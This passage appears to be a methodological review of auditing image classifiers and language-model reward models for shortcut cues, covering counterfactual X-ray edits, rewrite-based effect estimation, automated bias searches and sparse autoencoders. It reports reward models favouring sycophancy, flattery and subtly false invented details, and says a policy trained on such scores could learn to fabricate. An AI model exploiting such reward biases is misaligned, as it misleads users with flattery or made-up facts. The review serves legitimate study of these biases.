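| Skin cancer, ruler marks | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | +0.04 | +0.03 | 0.09 |

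The effects grew with the bias in the training data, as they should if the method works. The signed changes are more useful than the absolute changes in the last column. With balanced training data, editing the pacemaker still changed individual predictions by 0.12 on average, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. An auditor who looked only at the size of the changes might report a shortcut where there was none.

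Adding a cue and removing it can also change a model's prediction by different amounts. For the classifier trained on the most biased chest-drain data, adding a drain raised the predicted probability by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04, so an audit that only removed drains would have found almost no effect. The edits that removed drains may have left traces of them behind.

Weng and colleagues argue that this kind of test can show that a classifier relies on a particular feature, which a comparison of subgroups cannot. If a classifier does worse on X-rays without pacemakers, the cause may be some other difference between the two groups of patients. For instance, if X-rays with pacemakers also tend to carry text markers, the gap in performance cannot show which of the two the classifier relies on. The test also doesn't require diagnoses for the images, since the auditor only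 compares two outputs.

Newer image-editing models can follow written instructions. *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a diffusion model that removes pacemakers and tubes when given the prompt "Chest X-ray of a subject without support devices." But the model has no explicit causal constraints, so it could also alter features that are only correlated with the devices.

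### Starting from the prediction

FastDiME needs an auditor who already suspects a cue. An auditor who doesn't can change the image until the classifier assigns it a different label, then look at what is different. Members of the team that investigated the COVID-19 classifiers used this approach in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023). They audited five skin-lesion classifiers: two smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), two academic models (DeepDerm and ModelDerm), and a smaller reconstruction of the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma competition.

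For each classifier, the researchers trained generative adversarial networks to turn a picture of a lesion into two versions, one that the classifier would label benign and one it would label malignant. They removed a part of an earlier form of the technique that pushed each version to resemble real images with the same prediction, since this could introduce differences that had no effect on the classifier. They also compared the two versions with each other instead of with the original, so that a flaw the generator added to both would not look like a cue.

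Two dermatologists examined the pairs without knowing which version was which. They discarded images with visible artefacts, then described the differences in their own words. After each had done 100 pairs, the team grouped their descriptions into a list of options to speed up the work, though the dermatologists could still type in new ones. The final set came from 100 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, and 92 ordinary photographs.

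Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference, and most of the classifiers treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. Other differences were outside the lesion. Scanoma and ModelDerm leaned towards benign when the surrounding skin had more visible grooves. Hair and brown spots on the surrounding skin also affected the predictions, as did a pink tint across the picture. In 42 percent of the dermatoscope pairs for the competition model, the dermatologists noted a pinker background in one of the two versions. Nobody had listed these cues beforehand. The researchers call the dependence on tint almost certainly undesirable and suspect it came from differences in how people took or processed the images.

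The team could also check the pink tint without a generator. They shifted the colour of 20,260 images by a fixed formula and recorded each classifier's response. Pinker images made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, matching the dermatologists' descriptions. This is the strongest evidence in the study, but it applies only to tint, because the team had no reliable way to change skin texture or pigment patterns alone. The evidence for the other cues is that a retrained generator produced the same kinds of difference.

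The counts also do not measure effect size. They depend on what the generator tends to change and what a dermatologist can see, so a subtle cue with a large effect could appear rarely or never. Visible differences can also be ambiguous. The malignant versions often had darker surrounding skin, but the generator may have conflated skin tone with lighting, and the researchers could not tell which had influenced the classifiers.

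### When an edit changes more than the cue

Image generators learn from real images, in which diseases, devices and patients' traits occur together, so an edit may add features that nobody requested. *RoentMod* describes an editor that adds a disease to a chest X-ray. Two radiology readers each assessed 400 edited images and judged 93 percent realistic, but the study did not test how many real X-rays they would judge realistic. When the edit was meant to add a disease other than an enlarged heart, the readers often saw an enlarged heart as well, in 35 to 50 percent of images for most diseases and in 92 percent for fluid in the lungs, which often accompanies heart disease.

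The team added one disease at a time to normal X-rays and ran four existing classifiers on them. The paper's main finding is that all four gave higher probabilities for diseases the team had not added, which the team interprets as shortcut learning. But if the editor had also enlarged the heart, a higher score for an enlarged heart could have been correct. The team acknowledges that people reading the X-rays may also be unable to see some changes.

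Zhou (2026), in *Beyond Target Scores*, measured unintended changes directly. Several editors made an effusion progressively worse in 240 X-rays, over 20 steps, while a fixed classifier scored 14 other findings. For each finding k, the drift is

D_k = average over the steps of |v_k(edited image) − v_k(original image)|

where v_k is the classifier's probability for that finding. The median drift was 0.46 for an editor that pursued only a higher effusion score. It was 0.20 for one that also had a penalty for changing the other findings, and the effusion worsened almost as steadily.

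These figures are better for ranking editors than for judging any one of them. The paper defines drift as a difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, but it reports drift of 1.30 and 1.55 at the 90th percentile for two other editors, so its numbers cannot be on that scale. The penalised editor also used the classifier that measured the drift. In a small independent check, two radiology trainees ordered images by severity without knowing the intended order. Their order matched the intended one more closely for the penalised editor (a rank correlation of 0.61, against 0.47), but the confidence intervals overlap.

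Zhou's more important result is that the unintended changes tended to be largest for the findings most strongly associated with effusion in real X-rays. These errors do not average out over many images, as random errors would. If a classifier uses fluid in the lungs as a stand-in for effusion, and the editor adds both, the audit reproduces the confound it was supposed to remove.

One remedy is to confine the edit to a region, as FastDiME does with its mask. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) takes the same approach. Confining the edit can't help with a cue that affects the whole image, such as the direction from which the X-ray was taken. That direction can indicate how ill a patient is, because the beam usually passes from back to front in patients who can stand, while those too ill to stand are more often imaged from front to back.

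*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) used this cue to test its generator, RadCF. The researchers trained effusion classifiers on data with ten strengths of association between view and effusion. At the strongest, 81 percent of the back-to-front images showed effusion, compared with 0.6 percent of the others. They then used RadCF to switch the view in each test image. This changed the classifier's prediction for 11 percent of images at the weakest association and 47 percent at the strongest.

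As a control, the researchers made random edits to the original images, such as flips or slight colour changes. The share of changed verdicts stayed flat, so the biased classifiers were not just more sensitive to any alteration. But the randomly edited images did not pass through the generator, so they could not show whether the generator's artefacts affected the classifiers. A closer control would have been to run each image through RadCF without switching the view and then score it.

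A related experiment on the same data supports Weng's argument about subgroups. As the bias increased over three levels, the share of predictions that changed rose from 7 to 25 to 59 percent, but the gap in AUC between the two views changed little (0.08, 0.06 and 0.08). Comparing the AUC of subgroups would therefore not have distinguished a classifier that barely used the view from one that depended on it.

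Xing and colleagues also checked whether RadCF's edits left other features unchanged. After RadCF switched the view, a checking classifier detected the new view in 99.6 percent of images, but its effusion label matched the original in only 72.6 percent. Some of those mismatches are probably the classifier's own errors, since it was much less accurate on effusion than on view. When RadCF added or removed an effusion, the measured success rate on the same images ranged from 32 to 47 percent across six other classifiers. All six ranked the competing generators in nearly the same order, so such checks can help an auditor choose a generator, but they cannot establish that its edits changed only the cue.

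## Counterfactual rewriting of responses

An auditor who suspects that a reward model favours a cue can ask a language model to rewrite responses with more or less of it, then compare the scores. The rewriter often changes other things too, as do the image editors that remove pacemakers from X-rays. *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator; Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction that requires one extra rewrite per response.

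### The effect of a cue and the difference in averages

The simplest way to measure a cue needs no rewriting. The auditor sorts existing responses by whether they have the cue and subtracts one average score from the other:

naive difference = E[R(x, Y) | W = 1] − E[R(x, Y) | W = 0]

Here R is the reward model's score for response Y to prompt x, and W is 1 if the response has the cue and 0 if it does not. However, responses with the cue may differ from those without it in other ways. Suppose a reward model gives one point for a correct answer and ignores length. If 80 percent of the long responses and 50 percent of the short ones are correct, the long responses will score 0.3 points higher on average. Collecting more responses of the same kind would not change this gap.

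What the auditor wants is the average treatment effect (ATE), a term from the statistics of experiments:

ATE = E[R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0))]

Y(1) and Y(0) are a counterfactual pair, the same response with and without the cue. In the example, the ATE is zero because lengthening an answer without changing its correctness would not change the score. A dataset contains only one of the two versions, so the rewriter must produce the other.

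The effect can also differ between responses that already have the cue and responses that lack it. Reber and colleagues estimate the two effects separately and then average them, weighted by the size of each group. In Weng's chest-drain classifier, for example, adding a drain changed the prediction much more than removing one. The effect on responses that lack the cue is probably more useful to an auditor who wants to know what a policy could gain by adding it.

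### Rewriting once and rewriting twice

To see how a rewriter can produce misleading results, Reber and colleagues planted a confound in IMDB film reviews. They tested whether a review's score depended on its starting with a vowel, which should make no difference, and added typos only to the reviews that did. GPT-4o rewrote the reviews and FsfairX scored them. One review, with typos in 30 percent of its words, began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr".

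| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

GPT-4o was instructed to change only the opening, but it also corrected the spelling. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite and gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if the reward model penalized opening vowels. RATE instead compares the two rewrites, which both have correct spelling, and gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

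The full procedure is:

1. Label each response in the dataset as having the cue or lacking it.
2. Rewrite the response to reverse the label.
3. Rewrite the result to restore the original label.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the cue from the score of the one with it.
5. Average these differences over the dataset.

DeGrave and colleagues compared two generated skin images with each other for the same reason.

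The second rewrite does not have to recover the original text. In another review, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" so that the sentence opened with a vowel. It then removed the opening vowel by changing the phrase to "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewrites mention an ex-girlfriend, so this change of meaning could not favour either. The scores were −5.2 for the original, −5.2 for the first rewrite and −5.1 for the second. The estimated effect of the opening vowel is therefore 0 with a single rewrite and −0.1 with a double rewrite. The correction works on averages and can make an individual estimate slightly worse.

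### When the errors do not cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that, if two assumptions hold, their estimate is right on average and its random error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses. They do not argue that real rewriters and reward models always meet these assumptions.

The first assumption is that the rewriter's unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The assumption holds if GPT-4o corrects spelling both when it adds an opening vowel and when it removes one.

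It is much less plausible for length. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE to test five cues, and one of their examples lengthens a short sentence on the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds detail (jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day), jargon (the stress hormone cortisol) and hedging (people "may experience" benefits that the short version stated outright). A rewriter that shortened it again would probably remove all three, so the measured effect of length would include them. An auditor who considers detail part of length may accept that, but including the hedging is harder to justify.

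The assumption also fails if each rewrite repairs only some of the flaws. If GPT-4o had corrected half the typos each time, the second rewrite in the example would have had fewer typos than the first, and the estimated effect of the opening vowel would have included the effect of that difference.

The second assumption is that the unintended changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the cue is present. Suppose a reward model gives half a point for headings, but only in long responses, and the rewriter adds headings to everything. If the original responses were plain text, making them longer would not change their scores. But RATE would compare long responses with headings to short responses with headings, and would estimate that length adds half a point. That estimate would be correct for text in the rewriter's style, but not for the responses in the dataset.

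Some cues also make no sense for some responses. When Reber and colleagues rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to change its sentiment, they got a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". They read samples of the rewrites to catch such cases and used only datasets where the cue was consistently well defined. They concede that the quality of a rewrite is a matter of judgement.

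### Tests with a known answer

In the full version of the typo experiment, Reber and colleagues varied the share of misspelled words in reviews that began with a vowel. As the typos increased, the naive difference and the single-rewrite estimate both became more negative. The double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero, which is almost certainly the correct value.

In a second test, they replaced the reward model with a classifier based on DistilBERT, a small language model, that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Length should have little effect on such a classifier. They drew 11 samples of about 9,000 film reviews. The samples ranged from one where half the positive reviews were long to one where all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. The naive difference rose steeply as the correlation between length and sentiment grew. Both rewriting methods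 gave estimates near zero, but only the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew.

The typo experiment favours RATE because GPT-4o makes the same error, correcting spelling, when it rewrites in either direction. The second test is more demanding because it involves length, but extra detail or jargon that would change a reward model's score may not affect a sentiment classifier's output.

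An auditor can repeat this kind of test without knowing the true effect. In a third experiment, the researchers measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM, another reward model, while increasing the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in the data. The reward model stayed the same, so a sound estimate should not have changed. The naive difference grew, but the double-rewrite estimate remained nearly constant.

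In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a broader test of methods that measure the effect of a concept on a model's output. They specified how the concepts in a text influence one another and had a language model write texts from those specifications. To make a counterfactual pair, they changed one concept, kept the random inputs fixed and generated the text again, which let them calculate the true effect. Matching methods, which look for an existing text that differs in the concept but is otherwise similar, performed best overall, ahead of methods that rewrite texts, but still left substantial room for improvement. The tasks included detecting diseases and screening CVs, so the ranking may not hold for reward models.

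The two benchmarks also define an effect differently. In Toker's texts, changing one concept can alter others that depend on it, and the effect includes those changes. RATE instead tries to hold everything else fixed.

### How much reward models favour length

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. Because reward models use different scales, they divided each effect by the spread of the scores before comparing effects. The naive difference was much larger than the double-rewrite estimate for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for sentiment.

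The published scores for individual responses illustrate the gap between the single-rewrite and double-rewrite methods. One answer about video games was informal and lacked capital letters. When GPT-4o lengthened it, ArmoRM's score rose from 0.117 to 0.155, but when GPT-4o shortened the longer version, the score fell only to 0.147. Most of the gain evidently came from something other than length, perhaps the tidier writing. Across the eight randomly chosen answers, the average effect of length is 0.019 by the single-rewrite method and 0.002 by the double-rewrite method. Eight answers are too few to establish the size of the effect, and three of the eight double-rewrite differences are negative.

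NCSOFT built one of the models to correct several biases in FsfairX, including its preference for length. The correction looks like a clear success by the naive measure, but RATE suggests that it achieved less, partly because FsfairX's original length bias was smaller than the naive measure indicated. RATE also suggests that the correction may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluations. Their results cast doubt on simple correlations between score and length, such as those that Shen and Singhal reported, but they don't show that the bias doesn't exist. Singhal's policies did produce longer responses, and DeBERTa clearly favoured verbose answers in Fein's mathematics test. Length bias can be large in one reward model and small in another.

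The method is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid OpenAI about 60 dollars to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Labelling the responses and checking the rewrites by hand would add to the cost.

### Comparing the effect with people's preferences

A treatment effect shows that a feature changes the score, but not whether it should. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore collected human judgements on the same rewritten pairs. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness in four reward models trained on the same preference data and in three commercial language models acting as judges. For each cue, they rewrote 100 responses twice, and three people judged each pair.

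The reward models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4 percent of pairs on average, and on more than 50 percent for jargon and vagueness. List formatting had one of the strongest effects on the scores, but the models and judges disagreed on only about 15 percent of those pairs. An auditor who ranked cues by effect size would have put formatting near the top, although people mostly liked it too.

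Human preference is a poor standard for some cues, such as sycophancy. People chose sycophantic responses about 50 percent of the time, and the reward models did so about as often. This agreement is not reassuring if the people were responding to flattery. The language-model judges chose sycophantic responses about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

To find the source of these preferences, the researchers examined 2,500 examples from the training data. When only one of two responses contained a list, annotators chose that response 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. The small imbalance for jargon may have been enough for the reward models to learn a much stronger preference for it, as happened with length in Singhal's datasets.

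### Asking what would reverse a comparison

In the earlier *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) took individual pairs of responses that a reward model had ranked and looked for changes that would reverse each ranking. They chose 15 attributes in advance, including correctness, assertiveness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picked out the relevant words in both responses, then rewrote the preferred response to be worse in that respect, or the other one to be better, while staying close to those words.

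An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of pairs in which changing that attribute reverses the ranking. Jiang and colleagues calculated it for three small reward models on three datasets. Two of the models had the same architecture but different training data, and the one trained on harmlessness judgements was more sensitive to harmful content, as it should be.

The method can also show that two reward models agree for different reasons. Both models preferred a response that withheld private information about the owner of a phone number. Five changes reversed the first model's ranking, including making the response less assertive or less relevant. Only two reversed the second model's ranking, and one of them changed how the response handled sensitive content. The second model's preference seems to have had a better basis, although this is a single example. In some cases, adding disrespectful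 language raised the score, including in two larger models.

Unlike an average effect, a flip rate depends on how close the scores are within each pair in the dataset. If a cue raises a response's score by 0.3 points, adding it to the lower-scored response will reverse a ranking where the gap is 0.2 but not one where the gap is 1. Jiang and colleagues also compare each rewrite with an original response, so any general improvement or damage from rewriting affects the result.

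*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed list of attributes may be too coarse and can miss preferences outside it. Automatic searches, such as the one in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026), address the second problem. *RewardExplainer* also applies a stricter test to each proposed explanation. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response must raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response must lower its score. Most explanations failed. Across three reward models, those from Jiang's method passed both parts 19 to 23 percent of the time, and the best ones from *RewardExplainer* passed 41 to 48 percent of the time.

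Testing in both directions gives some protection against a rewriter that improves every response it rewrites. If every rewrite adds 0.5 points, adding a harmless feature will seem to raise the score, but removing it will not seem to lower it. However, the test will also miss a real effect smaller than 0.5 points. RATE could still detect such an effect, because both versions it compares would have gained the 0.5 points.

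### Effects that any edit would have

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) make the main criticism of edit-based measurement in 2026. They argue that every edit to a text is a compound treatment, since it changes the wording along with the feature of interest, and that language models react to changes of wording in general. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers to medical exam questions 14.9 percent of the time when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1 percent of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence. Without the second figure, the first would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

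To correct for this, they compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes the same share of the words. The shares must match because larger paraphrases have larger effects. On one question about patient care, the share of changed answers rose from 6 to 14 percent as the share of changed words rose from 5 to 60 percent. The researchers reran part of an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests showed a larger effect than a paraphrase did, all of them for colourful language in the smaller of two models.

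The comparison can still detect real effects. In short biographies of professors and nurses, changing the subject's gender from male to female lowered a model's log-odds of answering "professor" by about 0.5. This shift hardly ever changed the final answer, so a count of changed answers would have made it look negligible. The comparison can also be too strict, because a paraphrase may alter the meaning slightly and so raise the threshold that every other edit must exceed. The study of patient care also used only 100 cases.

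Yang and colleagues tested question-answering language models, not reward models, but the criticism applies to any measure that ignores the direction of a change. *DynaCF* (2026), for example, rewrites the preferred response to neutralise its formatting, verbosity or tone, and records the absolute change in its lead over the other response. Random movements in the score can then look like an effect, as they can in the absolute changes that Weng and colleagues measured. These movements tend to cancel in the ATE, which averages over many responses, and RATE's second rewrite deals with movements that go mostly one way. Neither the averaging nor the second rewrite removes a change that accompanies the cue in only one direction.

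A paraphrase baseline is therefore worth adding to a RATE audit mainly when effects are small or when counting reversed rankings. It will not work well for length, because it is hard to find a paraphrase that changes as many words as doubling a response does.

*VoirDire* (2026) formalizes the same concern for language models that act as judges. It uses rewrites to estimate which directions in the judges' scores reflect irrelevant features, and derives a limit on the estimate's error that is proportional to the size of the rewriting errors divided by the strength of the intended change. Imperfect rewrites can therefore be good enough, but weak cues require much cleaner rewrites than strong ones.

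### Rewrites as training data

Developers can also use rewritten responses to train a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the response with the exaggerated cue was rejected. Average disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and performance on RewardBench stayed about the same.

That approach needs a list of cues. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method meant to work without one. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of them. The reward model then learns to prefer the better version.

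Crome also trains the reward model to ignore irrelevant features such as length and formatting. It keeps both answers in a pair unchanged but replaces the question with an unrelated one. Neither answer is then useful, so the pair is labeled a tie. The training loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, which penalizes the model for scoring one answer higher because of its length or formatting. Crome does not create ties by paraphrasing an answer because, according to the paper, a paraphrase can accidentally change the content.

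With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2 to 87.8 percent, while RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs, reached 82.5 percent. Crome was also more accurate on 21 of 23 kinds of superficial alteration, such as added punctuation or irrelevant text. But in a version that scored each answer separately, Crome did worse than RRM on the benchmark's hardest chat questions, with 65.8 percent against 69.2 percent.

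In a variant of the test that hides the prompt, an auditor could replace the prompt with an unrelated question. This involves no rewriting of responses, so there are no rewriting errors to correct, but it does not identify the cue.

Training on rewrites does not always help. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, fine-tuned five reward models on pairs that differed in attributes such as length and confidence. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.0 percentage points on a benchmark where style conflicts with correctness, but lowered it for one model. Adjusting only the final scoring layer of each model raised accuracy by 8.3 points. The researchers also used rewrites to find those adjustments, but they included a separate term for changes common to all the rewrites, so that the rewriter's habits would not be mistaken for length or confidence. A reward model trained on rewrites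 may learn to recognise the same habits, which is a reason to use a different rewriter for the audit.

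## Searching for cues nobody has named

Rewriting responses can measure a cue's effect only after an auditor has thought of the cue. TCAV, OSCAR and simple correlations with length have the same limitation. A search for unnamed cues produces a list of guesses. Tests can remove wrong guesses but can't show which cues the list left out.

People have found many cues by looking at the data. Zech's team noticed the inverted colours of the emergency X-rays while going through the images by hand. Heatmaps have not reliably helped, since people in Adebayo's study who were not warned about possible cues did not reject the models that relied on those cues. Slice discovery, which looks for groups of cases where a model makes unusually many errors, needs correct labels to count the errors.

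A language model can read far more responses than a person can, but most of its guesses about what drives a reward model's preferences are wrong. He et al. gave GPT-4o pairs of responses, along with the reward model's preference, and asked which behaviours explained it. Only 35 to 38 percent of the explanations passed a test in which the researchers added and removed the behaviour. They then trained smaller models on explanations that had passed or failed, which raised the pass rate, but it stayed below half.

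### Proposing and testing candidates

Wang and colleagues built a search that alternates between guessing and testing. They applied it to Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. The search uses the model's scores but not its weights, so it would also work on a model that an auditor can only query.

The researchers searched 20 topics separately, including Python debugging, dream interpretation and requests to affirm a conspiracy theory, because a reward model's preferences can depend on the topic. Adding a list changed Skywork-V2-8B's score by only 0.02 points on a broad mix of prompts but raised it by 2.30 points when users asked for a how-to guide.

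For each topic, the search works as follows:

1. Six open language models answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the responses.
2. Another language model reads several responses to the same prompt, with their scores, and proposes features that set the high-scoring ones apart. Merging similar proposals leaves 64 candidates.
3. A rewriter adds each candidate feature to existing responses and changes as little else as possible. The reward model scores the versions with and without the feature, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better one.
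4. The search keeps the 16 most promising candidates, and a language model proposes four variations of each. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat, for a total of 320 candidates.

In step 2, the researchers reversed the scores, so that the best-scoring responses looked like the worst. This encouraged the language model to propose undesirable features. The instructions also omitted the aim of finding biases in a reward model, because the language model might otherwise have listed biases described in its training data.

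Step 3 produces two numbers for each feature A. R(A) estimates the feature's average treatment effect on the reward model's score, and J(A) is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the feature, with ties counted as half. The researchers call A a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning that the reward model favours the feature and the judge does not. The search preferentially keeps candidates that no other candidate beats on both numbers.

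Among hundreds of candidates, some will look like biases by chance, so the researchers measured the remaining candidates again on new prompts, using rewriters from three companies. They applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates tested. They also removed duplicates by hand, along with features that people would not object to. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

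A final test used another set of prompts and required a significant result with at least two of the three rewriters. Ten of the 17 candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. Four of the others had no significant effect on the reward. The remaining three raised it, but the judge's preference against them was not significant. One of these three was ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!"

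### Extra spaces and invented details

The search took four steps to find the bias that most surprised the researchers, a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics.

| Step | Candidate feature | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than normal from one word to the next | 0.91 | 0.22 |
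| 3 | Three spaces after each word instead of one | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The search that found the triple-space cue started from a typo in a single sampled response. The reward model penalised both typos and doubled words, so neither was a bias. They probably stayed in the search because the judge disliked them so much. None of the sampled responses contained triple spaces, so nobody could have found the cue by comparing them. The search might have missed it too without the typo.

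Each step used a different batch of prompts, so the fall from 0.91 to 0.41 does not show that triple spaces have a weaker effect than extra spacing in general. In a single pair, a gap of 0.41 would mean a predicted 60 percent chance that an annotator prefers the badly spaced version. The result is convincing because the two versions contain the same words, so content cannot explain the gap. The reward model also scored triple-spaced versions higher in most other topics that called for conversational text.

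Another confirmed bias was that, when asked about events that never happened, the reward model favoured responses that quoted a named official or agency without a source. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader feature that they wrote themselves, the inclusion of specific, subtly false details about the fictitious event. Adding such details raised the score by an average of 2.52 points, but the judge preferred the version with them in only 15.6 percent of pairs. For a single pair, a 2.52-point gap would correspond to a predicted 93 percent chance that an annotator prefers the version with the false details.

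A policy trained on such scores could learn to make up details when it has no information. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why RLHF can make answers more convincing without making them more accurate, but they did not train a policy to test this.

### How the judge and the rewriter affect the list

In this study, a confirmed bias is a feature that the reward model favours and Claude does not. People could reasonably disagree with Claude about some of the ten confirmed biases. One is suggesting that the user see a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing them distress. Another is adding a short checklist for reporting unethical behaviour to the platform or the police.

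Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little, because the biases they found are clearly undesirable to people. But this argument applies only to features that their search kept. If the judge shares a bias with the reward model, J(A) rises above 0.5 and the feature no longer counts as a bias. The language-model judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested usually chose the sycophantic response, so a search with such a judge could discard sycophancy as a harmless preference.

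The rewrites may also change more than the feature being tested. To save money, the researchers compared each rewrite with the original response, without the double-rewrite correction. Several of their published examples start from a bare refusal, such as "I can't help with that." Adding almost any feature to such a response also makes it longer and more informative. Using three rewriters protects against the quirks of any one of them, but not against changes that all three must make to add the feature. Adding an unrelated sentence of the same length would have been a useful control.

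Some features were often already present in the original response. For example, a third of the sampled responses to conspiracy theories praised the user's vigilance as responsible scepticism. Adding the feature to those responses would change little, so R(A) probably understates its effect.

### Planted cues and missed cues

To estimate how often the search misses a cue, the researchers planted three: opening with a word such as "Sure", using section headers, and using lists. They added a fixed bonus to the reward model's score whenever a response contained the cue, along with random noise. They then checked whether the language model proposed the cue in step 2.

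It often did, even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. But if the scores contained almost no information about the cue, the language model must have proposed the feature mainly because it was noticeable. The result is therefore less reassuring for cues such as a slight change in tone, which are harder to notice than headers or lists.

The language model proposed the planted feature most often when some responses had it and others did not, and less often when the feature was rare or nearly universal. These rates are imprecise because each condition had only ten trials. The test also covered only the first round of proposals, and later rounds can reach a feature that no sampled response contains, as the triple spaces example shows.

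Repeated refinement also did better in a comparison of search settings. With 320 candidates in each case, five rounds of testing worked best, followed by three and then one. The researchers ran each setting only once, so they treat this result as tentative.

The reward model may have had biases in the 15 topics where the study confirmed none. Paying for the judge was the biggest expense, so the study covers only one reward model.

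### Features inside a reward model

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct a model's internal activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of a roughly 7-billion-parameter preference model, learning about 32,000 features per layer. They examined the 2,000 pairs from HH-RLHF with the largest gaps in score. Removing every feature separately would have taken a lot of compute, so they used gradients to estimate each feature's effect and picked the 300 with the largest estimates. They then removed those one at a time and measured how the score changed.

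One feature responded to "I don't know" and lowered the score. Removing this feature raised the score of one preferred response from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features penalised web addresses so heavily that an irrelevant fact about Paris scored higher than answers containing them. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, as did saying that the user was right and the assistant was wrong.

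Removing the relevant features usually explained only part of a difference in score. The researchers spent a couple of hours trying to explain the rest but failed. They also found features for famous names and film titles that seemed important, but could not use them to write responses that exploited the preference model. Features from later layers were harder to interpret.

A reader of the post traced the penalty for web addresses more simply, by counting pairs in the HH-RLHF training data. "https://" appeared only in the preferred response in 199 pairs and only in the rejected one in 940. Another reader objected that developers already find strong cues by reading high-scoring responses and editing them to check. Riggs replied that the features can also reveal side effects of an edit. For example, shortening a response might remove its final full stop, which could affect the score separately.

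Nobody in that discussion had compared the two approaches directly. Wang and colleagues had less success finding undesirable features with sparse autoencoders than with their own search, though they still consider sparse autoencoders viable. Riggs also attributed some of the crude features to the preference model, which was not good at telling preferred responses from rejected ones.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model. GPT-4o named the autoencoder's features based on texts that activated them. The features associated with human preferences included mathematical reasoning and ethical considerations such as privacy. These names are guesses based on examples, so an auditor would still have to test what each feature responds to.

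This approach requires access to the model's weights, a large amount of text to train the autoencoders (Riggs and Brinkmann used about 125 million tokens), and time to interpret the features. But it can find cues that no language model has proposed and that have no fixed location in the text.

### Features in the preference data

A developer can also look for cues before training a reward model. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to seven preference datasets. They converted each response into a single embedding and, for each pair of responses, subtracted one embedding from the other. The autoencoder represented each difference with 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair.

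GPT-5 named each feature after reading five pairs that strongly activated it. The researchers dropped a name if it did not match the feature's activity on new pairs. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length. Some of the results were:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
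|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Annotators had reason to prefer responses that didn't mention sustainability, because in the examples the topic had little to do with the questions. They are unlikely to have been expressing a dislike of environmentalism, since 75 percent of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model trained on their labels could still learn to penalise sustainability when it is relevant.

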